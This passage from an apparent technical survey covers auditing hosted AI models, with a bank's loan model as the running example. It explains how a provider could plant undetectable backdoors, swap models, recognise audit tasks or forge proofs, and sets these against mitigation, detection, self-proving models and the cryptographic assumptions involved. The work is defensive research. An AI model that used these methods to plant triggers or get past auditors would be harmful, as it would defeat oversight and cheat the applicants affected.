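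A larger audit is more likely to accuse an honest provider falsely if the auditor compares the service with only one setting. Suppose the reference copy chooses a certain tool 50% of the time, and an honest provider's extra instructions raise this to 53%. Chance variation would hide the difference in 100 requests, but in 10,000 it is six standard deviations, and the auditor would almost certainly accuse the provider. The test correctly rejects the null hypothesis that the service chooses the tool as often as the reference copy, but that hypothesis is false even for this honest provider.

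Lu and colleagues found that three permitted settings changed a model's behaviour more than three modifications of its weights did. If an auditor allows enough deviation from the reference to accept those settings, the audit will also accept the modified weights.

Listing the permitted settings works better if the list is complete. When Mei and colleagues left out settings that discourage repetition, their test flagged the model developer's own service as dishonest in 26.9% of audits. Including those settings cut the rate to 3.5%. Results also depend on which honest services are tested. AgentProv did well in its designers' experiments, but when Lu and colleagues reimplemented it, it flagged 20% of honest services as dishonest even under default settings.

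Providers can also try to recognise the audit. A simple text classifier trained on ten leaked audits identified at least 99.6% of the test tasks that Lu and colleagues wrote themselves, but at most 1.1% of those they drew from real software projects that ordinary users were also working on.

A rejection is therefore a poor reason to impose a penalty, though it does justify demanding proofs. If an auditor tests an honest provider every month, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, there is a 46% chance that the auditor will falsely accuse the provider at least once within a year.

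Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, propose a compromise for providers willing to cooperate once, before deployment. The auditor trains a small add-on for each approved model that makes the model favour certain secret words when it summarises its reasoning. The auditor can later check the summaries for this mark without access to the service's internal records. But the mark identifies only the model that wrote the summary, so a bank's explanation of a refusal could carry the right mark even if another model had made the decision.

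### Fairness of the decisions people received

The provider can also use the daily log of commitments to certify fairness on customers' real queries, as the OATH scheme allows. If each entry includes the applicant's group, the provider can prove in zero knowledge that the demographic parity gap across all of last quarter's decisions was within the agreed tolerance.

Such a certificate has no sampling error, because it counts everyone in the log. If the log contains 500 minority applicants, the certificate gives the exact gap for those customers, whereas an audit with that many can give only a very imprecise estimate of the gap for future customers. The certificate also covers the decisions people actually received, whichever model made them.

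But the log must be accurate, and a provider could record some refusals of minority applicants as approvals. To check for this, the auditor can contact randomly chosen applicants after the provider has committed to the log, and compare their decision letters with the entries. If the minority makes up 5% of applicants, false entries in 0.1% of the log can hide 2 percentage points of the gap, and the auditor would need about 3,000 letters to have a 95% chance of finding a false entry.

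Sampling each group separately takes far fewer letters. To hide 2 points of the gap, the provider must falsify shares of the two groups' entries that add up to at least 2%. Checking about 150 letters from each group then gives the same 95% chance of finding at least one false entry, however small the minority is. The auditor should also compare the log with the bank's list of applicants, in case the provider has left some out. Even an accurate certificate covers only the past quarter, and the gap may change with the next model or new applicants.

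### A faithful service can still have a backdoor

Suppose the certified model itself contains a backdoor, and a customer triggers it by asking to borrow 20,013 instead of 20,000. The certified model approves the loan, so the provider can prove that the answer came from that model. Random checks and tests for substitution also find nothing wrong, because the provider is using the right model. Stopping this fraud requires changing how the service processes each application so that the trigger no longer works.

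## Protecting each query without finding the manipulation

The bank can't tell whether its loan model has a backdoor, but it controls which applications the model receives. It can query the model on other, randomly chosen applications and calculate the applicant's result from those answers, so the applicant's own form, and any trigger hidden in it, never reaches the model. This is a kind of mitigation, which means processing a model or its answers so that any manipulation has no effect. Kaneko calls mitigation the natural response when a defender can't obtain examples of the trigger.

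### Correcting an unreliable calculator

The technique dates from the 1980s, when computer scientists wanted reliable answers from buggy programs. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) introduces it with a program that adds and subtracts but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. Suppose the program is meant to keep only the last six digits of every result, so that the correct answer to 700,000 + 450,000 is 150,000. A user can get this answer without submitting 700,000 + 450,000 to the program.

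1. The user picks a random six-digit number u, say 812,345.
2. The user asks the program for 700,000 + u, which is 512,345, and for 450,000 − u, which is 637,655.
3. The user asks for the sum of these two answers, which is 150,000.

All three answers are correct with probability 0.85³, or about 61%, so one round gives a wrong result with probability at most about 39%. The user repeats the procedure with a new u each time and takes the most common result, without ever learning which inputs the program gets wrong. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that at least half of 501 rounds give a wrong result is at most about 2 in a million.

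This version works because the errors are scattered at random. A malicious programmer could make the program fail on every sum that starts with 700,000. Only one addition in a million starts with that number, but the user's first question in step 2 would trigger the error every time. To prevent this, the user can choose two random numbers r and s, ask for (700,000 + r) + (450,000 + s) and for r + s, and subtract the second answer from the first. Each question is now a random pair of numbers, so its chance of triggering an error equals the program's overall error rate, wherever the programmer puts the errors.

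The user prepares these questions with a few additions. This is worthwhile for a loan model, because adding numbers is easier than scoring an applicant, but it would be pointless for a calculator. A random self-reduction is a method that computes the answer to any chosen question from the answers to questions that are each random on their own.

### What it means to remove a backdoor

Many different loan models might err on 4% of applications. An honest provider gets one of them more or less by accident, while a dishonest provider picks one for the particular applications it gets wrong. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues define a backdoor as this freedom to choose among equally accurate models, and mitigation as removing that freedom.

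Their definition covers a procedure that can query the delivered model f and may also use correctly labelled examples. For every stream of applications in an agreed family, there must be an ideal distribution of clean models that doesn't depend on f. The procedure is secure if two conditions hold for every model f with an error rate of at most ε₀:

- **Security:** the distribution of the procedure's output is almost the same as the ideal one.
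- **Accuracy:** the output has an error rate of at most ε₁, except with negligible probability.

The bank therefore gets essentially the same clean answers whether or not the provider planted a backdoor. The answers can still be wrong for a particular applicant, but the provider can't choose which one. The procedure must also take less computation than training a new model.

The bank can check the error rate of f with a random sample. Accuracy audits can't detect backdoors, but here the bank only needs the model to be accurate. However, the bank can't always check whether the true answers have the structure that the procedure relies on.

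### Calculating one score from two random applicants

Suppose the model outputs a score, such as the expected loss on a loan, and the true score is nearly a linear function of n measurements. A linear score changes at a constant rate along any straight line through the space of possible applications, so the scores at two points on the line determine the scores at all the others. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues use this property to calculate the score of an applicant x* without showing x* to the model.

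1. The bank picks a random application x and draws the line from x* through x to the edge of the space.
2. It picks a second application x′ on the same line.
3. It asks the model for the scores of x and x′ and extends the trend back to x*.
4. It repeats this with new lines, discards pairs that lie too close together, and takes the median of the results.

If x and x′ lie at distances r and r′ from x*, the result of step 3 is

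( r · f(x′) − r′ · f(x) ) / ( r − r′ )

Scores of 0.62 at distance 0.9 and 0.58 at distance 0.6 give an estimate of 0.50. Taking the median protects the bank from applications that the model scores badly. If these make up at most 1% of all applications, each remaining estimate is bad with probability at most 32%, so with enough lines the median is almost certain to be good.

In step 2, x′ must also look like a random application on its own. The bank therefore picks the distance r′ with a probability density proportional to r′ⁿ⁻¹, which strongly favours distant points and makes x′ uniformly distributed over the whole space. Picking x′ uniformly along the line would select points near x* too often. Suppose there are 20 measurements and the space is a 20-dimensional ball centred on x*. The inner half of each line lies in a ball with half the radius, which contains only 1/2²⁰ of the volume, or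 about one application in a million, yet half of the uniform picks would land there. A provider could falsify every score in that smaller ball and spoil half of the bank's second points while barely affecting the model's accuracy.

The method needs no labelled examples, while learning a linear rule takes on the order of n. For each applicant, it makes up to 640s queries, where the bank chooses s to set the level of security. With s = 20, the limit is 12,800 queries, and the proof implies a failure probability below one in a billion.

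The main drawback is lost precision. In 20 dimensions, both random points usually lie far from x* and at similar distances from it, so extending the line magnifies small errors. To guarantee a score within δ of the ideal one, the model must be accurate to within δ/(20n) on at least 99% of applications, and the true scores must be equally close to linear. For n = 20 and δ = 0.05, the permitted error is 0.000125. The provider can also still raise or lower a chosen applicant's score by up to δ.

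An improved method prevents the provider from shifting any applicant's average result, though the provider can still make the results more variable. It uses labelled examples to measure and subtract the provider's bias, and assumes that the noise in the true scores is harmless and independent. It also magnifies errors slightly less than the method it improves on.

The same approach works for polynomials, which can include products such as income times debt. For a polynomial of degree d, the bank queries d + 1 points on each line. Ignoring constants, the error grows by a factor of (nd²)ᵈ, which is 6,400 for n = 20 and d = 2. Vafa and colleagues describe an older version for whole-number arithmetic with remainders, where correct answers are exact and the error isn't magnified, but credit scores don't use that kind of arithmetic.

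All these methods for scores assume that applications are spread evenly over a region without holes or dents. But real incomes, debts and ages cluster and depend on one another. A random point in the region might describe a 19-year-old with 40 years of mortgage payments, and a model's accuracy on real applicants is little evidence of its accuracy at such a point.

### Building a clean model from the suspect one

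For yes/no decisions on forms of ticked and empty boxes, the bank can produce a whole new model. This requires the correct decision to have only a few nonzero Fourier coefficients, as in the earlier example where f = ½a + ½b + ½c − ½abc. A function is τ-heavy if each of its coefficients is either zero or at least τ in size, so this one is ½-heavy.

1. The bank queries the suspect model on applications of its choice and uses the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, a standard method from cryptography, to list the sets of boxes with large coefficients.
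2. It estimates each listed coefficient from random, correctly labelled examples, without using the suspect model.
3. It adds up the terms and approves the application if the total is positive.

The provider can influence only the list, and it loses that influence if the model is accurate enough. If the suspect model and the best τ-heavy function each have an average squared error of at most (τ/6)², their corresponding coefficients differ by at most τ/3. A true coefficient of at least τ therefore remains at least 2τ/3 in the model, and one that should be zero is at most τ/3. The bank sets its cut-off between these values and gets the same list from every sufficiently accurate model, so the provider cannot use it to put a signature check or a list of favoured customers into the finished formula.

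Here the bank extracts the list itself, so it doesn't have to test it for omissions as it would in the protocol for checking a delegated model. A method of this kind can't relax the accuracy condition very far, because if the bank tolerated a squared error of τ², a provider could remove a whole coefficient of its choice.

That condition is strict because it requires an error rate of at most (τ/12)² for yes/no decisions. A decision tree with five questions can have coefficients as small as 1/16, so the limit can be as low as about 3 errors in 100,000 applications. The correct decisions must also match a rule of this kind with an error rate that low. No lender can predict defaults that well, although a model that imitates a written lending policy might meet the condition.

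| True answers | What the bank gets | Labelled examples | Queries to the suspect model | Learning without the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly linear in n measurements | One score | None | Up to 640s | On the order of n examples |
| Nearly a polynomial of degree d | One score | None | On the order of ds | At least n to a power proportional to d |
| Nearly a τ-heavy rule on n boxes | A whole model | On the order of (s + log(1/τ)) / (τ²(ε₁ − 4ε₀)) | Polynomial in n, 1/τ and s | About n^(log n) steps for rules of degree log n, by the known method |

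In the last row, the number of labelled examples doesn't depend on the number of boxes. The saving is mainly in computing time. Researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method can learn from random examples alone a rule that depends on an unknown set of log n boxes.

### Why the bank must know something about the true answers

Suppose a separate coin toss decided whether each possible loan applicant repays. The correct answers for other applications would not help predict the next one, so a bank could only record the cases it had seen and guess the rest. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that in this situation, k labelled examples and q queries to a model that always answers correctly are no better than k + q labelled examples, up to a constant factor. If the model can give false answers, comparing a false answer with the answers for other applications can't expose it.

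Structure in the answers isn't enough if the method must work for every possible stream of applications. A 2009 theorem by Vitaly Feldman implies that queries then hardly reduce the number of examples needed. A learner without query access could draw a moderately large random sample, pretend that no other applications exist, and look up the answer to every query in the sample. This argument doesn't apply to the mitigation methods because they assume that applications are spread evenly over the whole space, which such a sample can't imitate.

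Whether language has a usable structure is an open question. In the lecture slides *Cryptography and AI*, Vaikuntanathan points to recent findings about language models. The findings concern a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text, a column for every continuation, and the logarithm of the continuation's probability in each cell. Apart from scattered exceptions, a few rows roughly determine the others. In one example, the row for a children's story about a boy who loves frogs is close to a weighted sum of the rows for three nonsense phrases.

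A bank might therefore be able to reconstruct a model's reply to a customer's letter from the model's replies to unrelated text. But this pattern describes how existing models behave, while the security proofs require a pattern in the correct answers. A dishonest provider could also build a model that breaks the pattern for the customers it wants to target.

### Why sampling near the application isn't enough

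Randomised smoothing is a better-known way to wrap a model in a protective procedure, and it needs no assumption about the true answers. The bank adds random noise to the applicant's numbers many times, queries the model on each noisy version, and takes the majority decision. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the probability that the model gives the majority decision on a noisy copy. A theorem by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter from 2019, which Vafa and colleagues present, guarantees that the smoothed decision stays the same for every application within a distance of

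R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With noise of 500 dollars and p = 90%, R is about 641 dollars. If the smoothed model refuses an application for 20,000 dollars by this margin, it also refuses one for 20,013, so the customer who bought that trigger gets nothing for it.

Too little noise gives a small radius, but too much makes all applicants look alike and reduces accuracy. The bank also has to estimate p from a limited number of noisy copies.

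The theorem guarantees that a decision is stable, not that it is correct. A provider that wants to deny one person a loan can make the model refuse everyone whose application has similar numbers. Nearly all the noisy copies of that person's application then fall inside the corrupted region, and smoothing returns the false refusal with p close to 1 and a large certified radius. In the 20-dimensional ball, a region half as wide as the ball holds only one application in a million, so an accuracy audit won't reveal the change.

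Random self-reduction resists this attack because it spreads its queries over the whole space. To corrupt a noticeable share of them, the provider would have to corrupt the same share of all applications, and the model would then fail the accuracy check. Smoothing is useful against small triggers when the provider hasn't prepared for it, and it works with far more kinds of model. Vafa and colleagues ask whether the two approaches could be combined.

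### Flagging a triggered application

The bank could try to flag triggered applications instead of cleaning every answer, as in the game that Christiano and colleagues designed. In this game, the trigger is random, the attacker alters at most a fraction ε of the answers, and both the original and the altered model belong to a known family. The family is ε-defendable with confidence p if some defender wins with probability at least p.

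The attacker must choose the original model before seeing the trigger. Otherwise, it could choose an original model that already behaves unusually on the trigger, then remove that behavior in the altered model. Suppose each model in the family approves exactly one application. An attacker who knew the trigger could choose an original model that approved only the trigger and an altered one that approved only some other random application. Whether or not the model had been altered, the defender would see a model with a single approval and a random application that it refuses, so it could only guess which model it had been given.

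With the proper order and unlimited computing power, the defender can predict the suspicious answer from a random sample of the model's other answers, as described earlier. Each sample must be small to limit the chance of including an altered answer, which is at most one in five with fewer than about 1/(5ε) applications. The defender repeats the prediction many times with new samples and flags the application if most predictions disagree with the model's answer.

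For a family with VC dimension d, the chance of a mistake is at most about 15dε. With d = 50, this bound is 0.075% if the attacker can alter one answer in a million and 7.5% if it can alter one in 10,000. At one in 1,000 the bound is 75%, which is worse than guessing. No other method can do much better. If the stream consists of d equally likely applications and the family contains every pattern of decisions on them, the attacker can reverse one decision, and the change can't be inferred from the other answers.

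The prediction method in this proof takes exponential time. A defender with limited computing power can replace it with an efficient learning program, if one exists for the family. Some families can be defended efficiently but not learned efficiently. One example is a family of random functions. Any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find one that differs from the original on only a few, and defence is trivial. Christiano and colleagues prove that such families exist in a model of computation where every program can consult a shared random function, and conjecture that they also exist without one.

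An attacker can defeat every efficient defender of the family of all reasonably sized programs by changing a single answer. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist and that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This kind of obfuscation scrambles programs so that, if two programs have the same size and behaviour, nobody can feasibly tell which of them a scrambled version came from. The original model computes random-looking answers from a secret key. The altered model contains a modified key that gives the same answers everywhere except at the trigger, and reveals nothing about the correct answer there. The attacker inserts the opposite answer at the trigger and scrambles the program, so a defender who can read every line still can't efficiently tell that the answer is wrong.

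In the fast check for decision trees, the defender follows the suspicious application down the tree and flags it if the path is unusually long. Suppose each question has two equally likely answers, the tree has at most 1,000 endpoints, and the attacker can change the tree's decision on at most one application in a trillion. An ordinary application takes a path of 20 or more questions less than 0.1% of the time. If the trigger's path had fewer than 20 questions in both the original and altered trees, the trees would disagree on every application that follows both paths, and more than one application in a trillion does. The trigger's path must therefore be long in the altered tree, unless it was already long in the original. This check doesn't carry over directly to loan models that add up the results of many shallow trees.

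### Who chooses the application

Both approaches protect individual decisions, but they restrict the attacker in almost opposite ways.

| | Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues | Christiano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stream of applications and original answers | Nature determines them | The attacker chooses them |
| Application to protect | The attacker chooses it | Chance chooses it |
| True answers | May contain noise | Match a model in the family exactly |
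| Defender's access | Black-box, in some methods with correctly labelled examples | White-box, with examples labelled by the suspect model |
| Goal | An answer that the provider couldn't influence | Detecting whether the model's answer was altered |

A provider that sells triggers such as 20,013 designs them itself, so the guarantee for random triggers doesn't apply. The bank needs protection for applications that the attacker chooses, which random self-reduction provides if the true answers have the right structure. The game with random triggers fits an employee who takes a bribe to alter a finished model for one applicant. When the company built the model, the employee didn't know who would offer the bribe, and the applicant may be fairly typical.

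### When mitigation is possible and detection isn't

A bank that can calculate a clean decision could also compare it with the model's own and investigate any difference. This suggests that mitigating bad inputs and detecting them are equally hard. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, prove that this holds for classification, where each input has one correct answer, but not for tasks with many acceptable answers. They assume that the company training the model is honest and that the attacker only supplies inputs designed to make the model fail.

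A defence by detection must flag any batch of inputs on which the model makes too many errors, and must rarely flag ordinary inputs. A defence by mitigation may either flag such a batch or answer it correctly. For classification, each kind of defence can be converted into the other, and the only loss is that error rates grow by constant factors. To turn detection into mitigation, the defender returns the model's answers together with the detector's flag. To go the other way, the defender flags a batch whenever the mitigation procedure's answers differ too much from the model's.

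The second conversion fails when a model writes text. Two good letters explaining the same loan refusal will rarely match word for word, so a difference between them isn't evidence of manipulation. That doesn't rule out a cleverer detector, so Gluch and Goldwasser construct an artificial task for which no efficient detector works.

Each question in this task has a difficulty level k, and a correct answer is an item whose level is at least k + √k, rounded down. An item of level k contains a zero-knowledge proof that somebody knows k different digital signatures on the same message. Every training example reveals one new signature, so a model needs about k examples to answer questions of level k. High levels are extremely rare in ordinary use. Half of all questions are encrypted with a scheme that lets the model compute an encrypted answer without revealing the question to it.

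Suppose the company trains on 10,000 examples. The attacker starts with an easy question and feeds each of the model's answers back in as the next question. After about 200 rounds, ignoring constant factors, it reaches a question that the model can't answer, which it encrypts and submits. A detector with any polynomial number of examples can't tell this from an ordinary encrypted question. The attacker needs only a constant number of examples.

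The company can still answer the question correctly. It collects about 200 extra examples that the attacker hasn't seen and uses their signatures to build a slightly stronger model. The attacker can extract questions from the original model only up to a level of about 10,100, and the stronger model can answer questions up to that level. The company computes the answer under encryption, without learning whether the question was hard. In general, mitigation for a model trained on K examples requires only about √K extra ones.

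The proof assumes three cryptographic tools: identity-based fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data and gives users separate keys; short zero-knowledge proofs that anyone can check; and signatures that nobody can feasibly forge, even by producing a new signature for a message that already has one. The task is unlike anything a bank would do, but it rules out a general theorem that whoever can mitigate bad inputs can also detect them. It also shows why holding back data is useful, since the extra examples can date from the original training period as long as the attacker never sees them.

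The equivalence for classification is compatible with the existence of undetectable backdoors, because it concerns detecting a bad input once it arrives and its proof relies on an honest trainer. Gluch and Goldwasser leave open whether the equivalence also holds when the trainer is the attacker.

### Models that prove each answer

The bank could avoid assumptions about the training and the population by requiring the model to prove that each answer is correct. Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum (2025) call such models "self-proving". According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a fixed, hand-coded program questions the model about each answer before accepting it. A proof of inference would show only that the model produced the answer.

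A simple example is finding the largest number that divides both 1,071 and 462. A model outputs 21 and the equation 21 = 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071. The checker confirms that 21 divides both numbers and that the equation is correct. Any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 must also divide the right-hand side, which equals 21, so no common divisor can be larger than 21. Because a false answer has no valid proof, the check works regardless of who trained the model or what triggers it contains.

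For harder questions, the checker and the model exchange several messages, and the checker accepts a false answer only with a small probability. This soundness guarantee holds for every input and every prover, including a model trained by a dishonest provider. But the model's ability to prove its correct answers is measured only on average over typical inputs, so the provider could train it to fail to prove correct answers for one particular customer. The bank would need another way to handle unproved cases, such as a human decision.

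Checking must also take little computation. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) describes doubly-efficient interactive proofs, in which an honest prover needs only polynomial time and the checker's time is nearly proportional to the length of the input. These proofs are sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power. They exist for large classes of computation, but they first require a mathematical definition of a correct answer.

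Self-proving models therefore suit arithmetic, searches and other tasks with a precise test of correctness, especially when finding an answer is much harder than checking it. A model that searches a million bank transfers for money moving in a circle can prove it found one by listing the transfers involved. Proving that no such circle exists takes a more elaborate exchange. Nobody can write a checker for "this applicant will repay", because the application doesn't determine the answer. The bank could still require proofs that the model added up an applicant's debts correctly and applied the written lending rules, and use other protections for the prediction of default.

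## The assumptions behind the guarantees and how they have fared

A correctly drawn sample of loan applications gives a reliable error rate no matter how powerful the provider's computers are. Most of the other guarantees hold only while certain mathematical problems remain too hard to solve in practice. In the second half of 2026, researchers working with AI weakened or refuted several long-standing beliefs about such problems.

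### What each guarantee rests on

Several guarantees depend on the difficulty of learning with errors, the problem of recovering a list of secret numbers from approximate equations. Suppose the secret is (3, 5) and each result is reduced to its remainder after division by 23. Then 4·3 + 7·5 gives 1, but the published result might be 2 because each equation includes a small random error. School algebra would recover the secret if there were no errors, but nobody has published a feasible method that works with the errors and several hundred secret numbers. The continuous form of the problem uses random real numbers as coefficients and keeps only the part of each result after the decimal point.

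Sparse PCA is the problem of deciding whether a set of random points varies unusually along a hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates. It is hard if the planted clique problem is hard.

Some proof systems also need a trusted setup, in which someone generates public parameters from secret random numbers and then deletes those numbers. Anyone who keeps a copy of the secret numbers can forge proofs of false statements.

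| Guarantee or limit | What it rests on | If that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Measured error rate or parity gap | Random sampling only | The estimate may be wrong |
| Removing a backdoor by random self-reduction | Random sampling and structure in the true answers | The corrected answers may be wrong |
| The provider can't change its model after seeing the audit set | Collision-resistant hashing: nobody can find two files with the same hash | The provider can pick a model to fit the audit set |
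| Applicants' receipts and the regulator's signed approval | Unforgeable signatures | Outsiders can fake them |
| Some backdoors escape every black-box test | Unforgeable signatures of some kind exist | The proof of undetectability is lost |
| A backdoor in random Fourier features escapes white-box tests | Continuous learning with errors | Auditors can detect the backdoor |
| A backdoor in a one-layer ReLU network escapes white-box tests | Sparse PCA, and so planted clique | Auditors may be able to detect the backdoor |
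| The provider can't see which answers the regulator retrieves | Learning with errors | The provider can identify the audit set and the canaries |
| Proofs that anyone can check without exchanging messages | Usually a hash that behaves like a random function | The provider may be able to prove false statements |
| Some of the shortest proofs, such as Groth16 | Trusted setup and elliptic curves | The provider can prove false statements |

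### A break can help either side

A fast method for solving continuous learning with errors would let an auditor detect the backdoor in random Fourier features by distinguishing the provider's doctored random numbers from genuine ones. It would probably also let the provider decrypt the regulator's private queries, because their encryption relies on the closely related standard form of the problem.

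A method for forging signatures would help the auditor less, because it requires the provider's verification key, which black-box queries don't reveal. An auditor with the weights might find the key in them, forge a signature and show the bank an application that triggers the backdoor.

The black-box theorem also needs only some secure signature scheme to exist, so a cheating provider whose scheme breaks can use another in its next model. The failure of a single scheme tends to hurt auditors more, because a regulator has to replace every approval it signed with that scheme.

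### HAWK and the RSA records

HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that resist quantum computers. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how its Claude Mythos Preview model had found an unexploited symmetry in HAWK's lattice. For HAWK-256, a small version, this reduced the expected number of steps needed to recover the secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. The attack still takes exponential time, and doubling the key size would restore the original security, but larger keys would reduce HAWK's efficiency, which was its main attraction. The Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme the next day.

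Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no audit depended on it. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the attack doesn't carry over to Falcon, a related scheme that NIST, the US standards institute, is standardising. The attack used only well-known tools, applied more thoroughly than before, so other lightly studied schemes may have similar weaknesses.

A smaller result from the same research matters more for audits. Anthropic found improved attacks on Poseidon, a hash function designed to run efficiently inside zero-knowledge proofs. The gain was less than tenfold, which removes at most about 3 bits from 128-bit security. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* attributes the strength of ordinary ciphers to their deliberately messy design. Poseidon gives up some of that messiness to make proofs faster, so an auditor who can accept slower proofs might prefer an older hash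 function.

RSA signatures are secure only if nobody can recover two secret primes from their product. In September 2026, an engineer named Eric Lu factored RSA-260, a 260-digit challenge number, as Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* reported. Later that month, Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, published the factors of a slightly longer number, which he had found with Claude. Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics processors, and the job took ten days and about 30 processor-years, according to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*

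RSA-896 has 896 bits, while keys in practical use have at least about 2,000. By the standard formula for the best published factoring method, a 2,048-bit number takes roughly 35 billion times as much work to factor, or about a trillion years on one such processor. These records therefore don't threaten a regulator's RSA signatures at normal key lengths, and they have no bearing on hash commitments or lattices.

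### Weaknesses that nobody has published

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies haven't named the schemes or published their methods. They say that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected and that the public faces no immediate threat. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, told people in a post to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

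If Prince is right, this matters far more for audits than the factoring records do. Groth16 and the common versions of PLONK, another popular proof system, depend on elliptic curves for their soundness. A provider that could break the curve could forge a proof that a discriminating loan model has no parity gap, and the auditor's check would accept it. Proof systems built only from hash functions don't have this weakness, but their proofs are usually longer.

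A proof only has to be unforgeable until the auditor has checked it. One that the auditor received and dated in 2024 remains good evidence if nobody could break the curve then, even if someone breaks it later. Secrecy has to last much longer, because a provider that stores a regulator's encrypted queries could decrypt them years later if the encryption fails, and learn which canaries the regulator was using. Groth16 proofs hide the weights even from someone with unlimited computing power, so later advances in computing won't let anyone extract the weights from them.

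### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In 3-SAT, a solver must set n variables to true or false so that every condition on a list holds, where each condition involves at most three variables. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted it. The algorithm in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) takes 2^(o(n)) steps, so as n grows, the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n.

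That is still far from polynomial time. For example, 2^(n/log n) is also 2^(o(n)), and with a million variables it is about 2^50,000.

An attacker can translate signature forgery into 3-SAT, because checking a signature is a short computation, but the translation needs a variable for nearly every step of the check. If the secret key has 256 bits and the check takes 100,000 steps, a 3-SAT method that takes 2^(n/log n) steps on n variables would need about 2^6,000 steps, while trying every key takes only 2^256. The refutation therefore does not disprove the belief that nobody can forge signatures in polynomial time. Nor does it disprove the same belief about solving lattice problems, and whether P equals NP remains open.

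The practical effect is smaller still. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's best algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. This threshold applies to OpenAI's algorithm, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes a simpler refutation from November.

Claims of fully exponential hardness have fared much worse. Any argument that an attack must take 2^(cn) steps because 3-SAT does is now invalid. Researchers have also used OpenAI's result to attack structured lattices in slightly less than exponential time on ordinary computers, according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers who review such discoveries. Designers who relied on fully exponential hardness for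 structured lattices need a new argument.

None of the guarantees in the table assumes the hypothesis. The planted clique problem never offered fully exponential protection, because a known search solves it in about n^(log n) steps.

### Learning with errors after November 2026

Practical lattice schemes often use equations with a repeating algebraic pattern, so a short key can describe many equations. On November 30, CIRG assessed new results by Anthropic about both the structured versions and the original, unstructured version.

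The main result is a quantum algorithm for some structured lattice problems. For a fixed number of repeating blocks, each of size n, it takes n^(O(log n)) steps, far fewer than exponential for large n. But the constants are so large that even 2^1,000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the two current NIST standards that use such lattices. These standards also gain security by adding blocks while keeping n at 256, whereas the speed-up grows with n. CIRG expects the attack to improve but leaves open whether the improvements will make the standards any easier to break.

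Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, with or without a quantum computer, and some of its other results strengthen the theory behind them. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that such stress-testing strengthens cryptography. These findings help the bank because private retrieval based on plain learning with errors looks safer, but they also hurt it because the lattice backdoor, which rests on unstructured lattices too, looks more secure. A regulator that switched to structured lattices for speed would give up part of this assurance.

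Since 2015, the fastest method with a complete proof for finding the shortest vector in an n-dimensional lattice had taken about 2ⁿ steps. *Solving the Shortest Vector Problem in 2^(0.6039n) Time via Mid-point Hessian* (Hhan, 2026) reduced this to about 2^(0.604n), and *Finding a Shortest Vector and More in 2^(n/2+o(n)) Time* (Hhan, 2026) reduced it to about 2^(n/2). Both running times are still exponential. Cryptographers already choose key sizes using faster methods that lack complete proofs, so the new results shouldn't change those sizes.

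Simon (2026), in *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem*, presents a disputed method that would also solve learning with errors in polynomial time on a quantum computer. Other researchers published a theorem that appears to rule out the approach, and Simon posted a revised version in October. If Simon is right, the proof behind the lattice backdoor would lose its basis, though an auditor would need a large quantum computer to exploit this.

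In the worst case, every form of public-key encryption would be breakable but one-way functions would survive, a scenario cryptographers call Minicrypt. One-way functions are enough to build signatures, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs, so the regulator could still certify a committed model on fresh data. However, it couldn't privately retrieve answers from a single provider. The provider would lose the lattice backdoor's guarantee of secrecy but could still plant backdoors that no black-box test detects.

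### Proofs with a missing check

A certificate can also fail even if the computational problems it relies on are as hard as assumed. In an interactive proof, the auditor picks random questions. A non-interactive proof usually derives them from a hash of the provider's earlier messages. Designers justify this by treating the hash as a random function, which no real hash is. In 2025, cryptographers showed how a dishonest prover could prove false statements in some non-interactive proof systems. If only the auditor needs convincing, they can avoid this risk by using an interactive proof.

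A more ordinary danger is a mistake in the circuit, the list of equations that the provider's secret numbers must satisfy. Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* how one missing equation can make a proof worthless.

Suppose a loan model stores 0.42 as 420. Multiplying two such numbers gives a result that is 1,000 times too large, so the circuit must divide by 1,000. For the product v = 420,300, the provider supplies a quotient q and a remainder r, and the circuit checks that

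v = 1,000·q + r, with 0 ≤ r < 1,000

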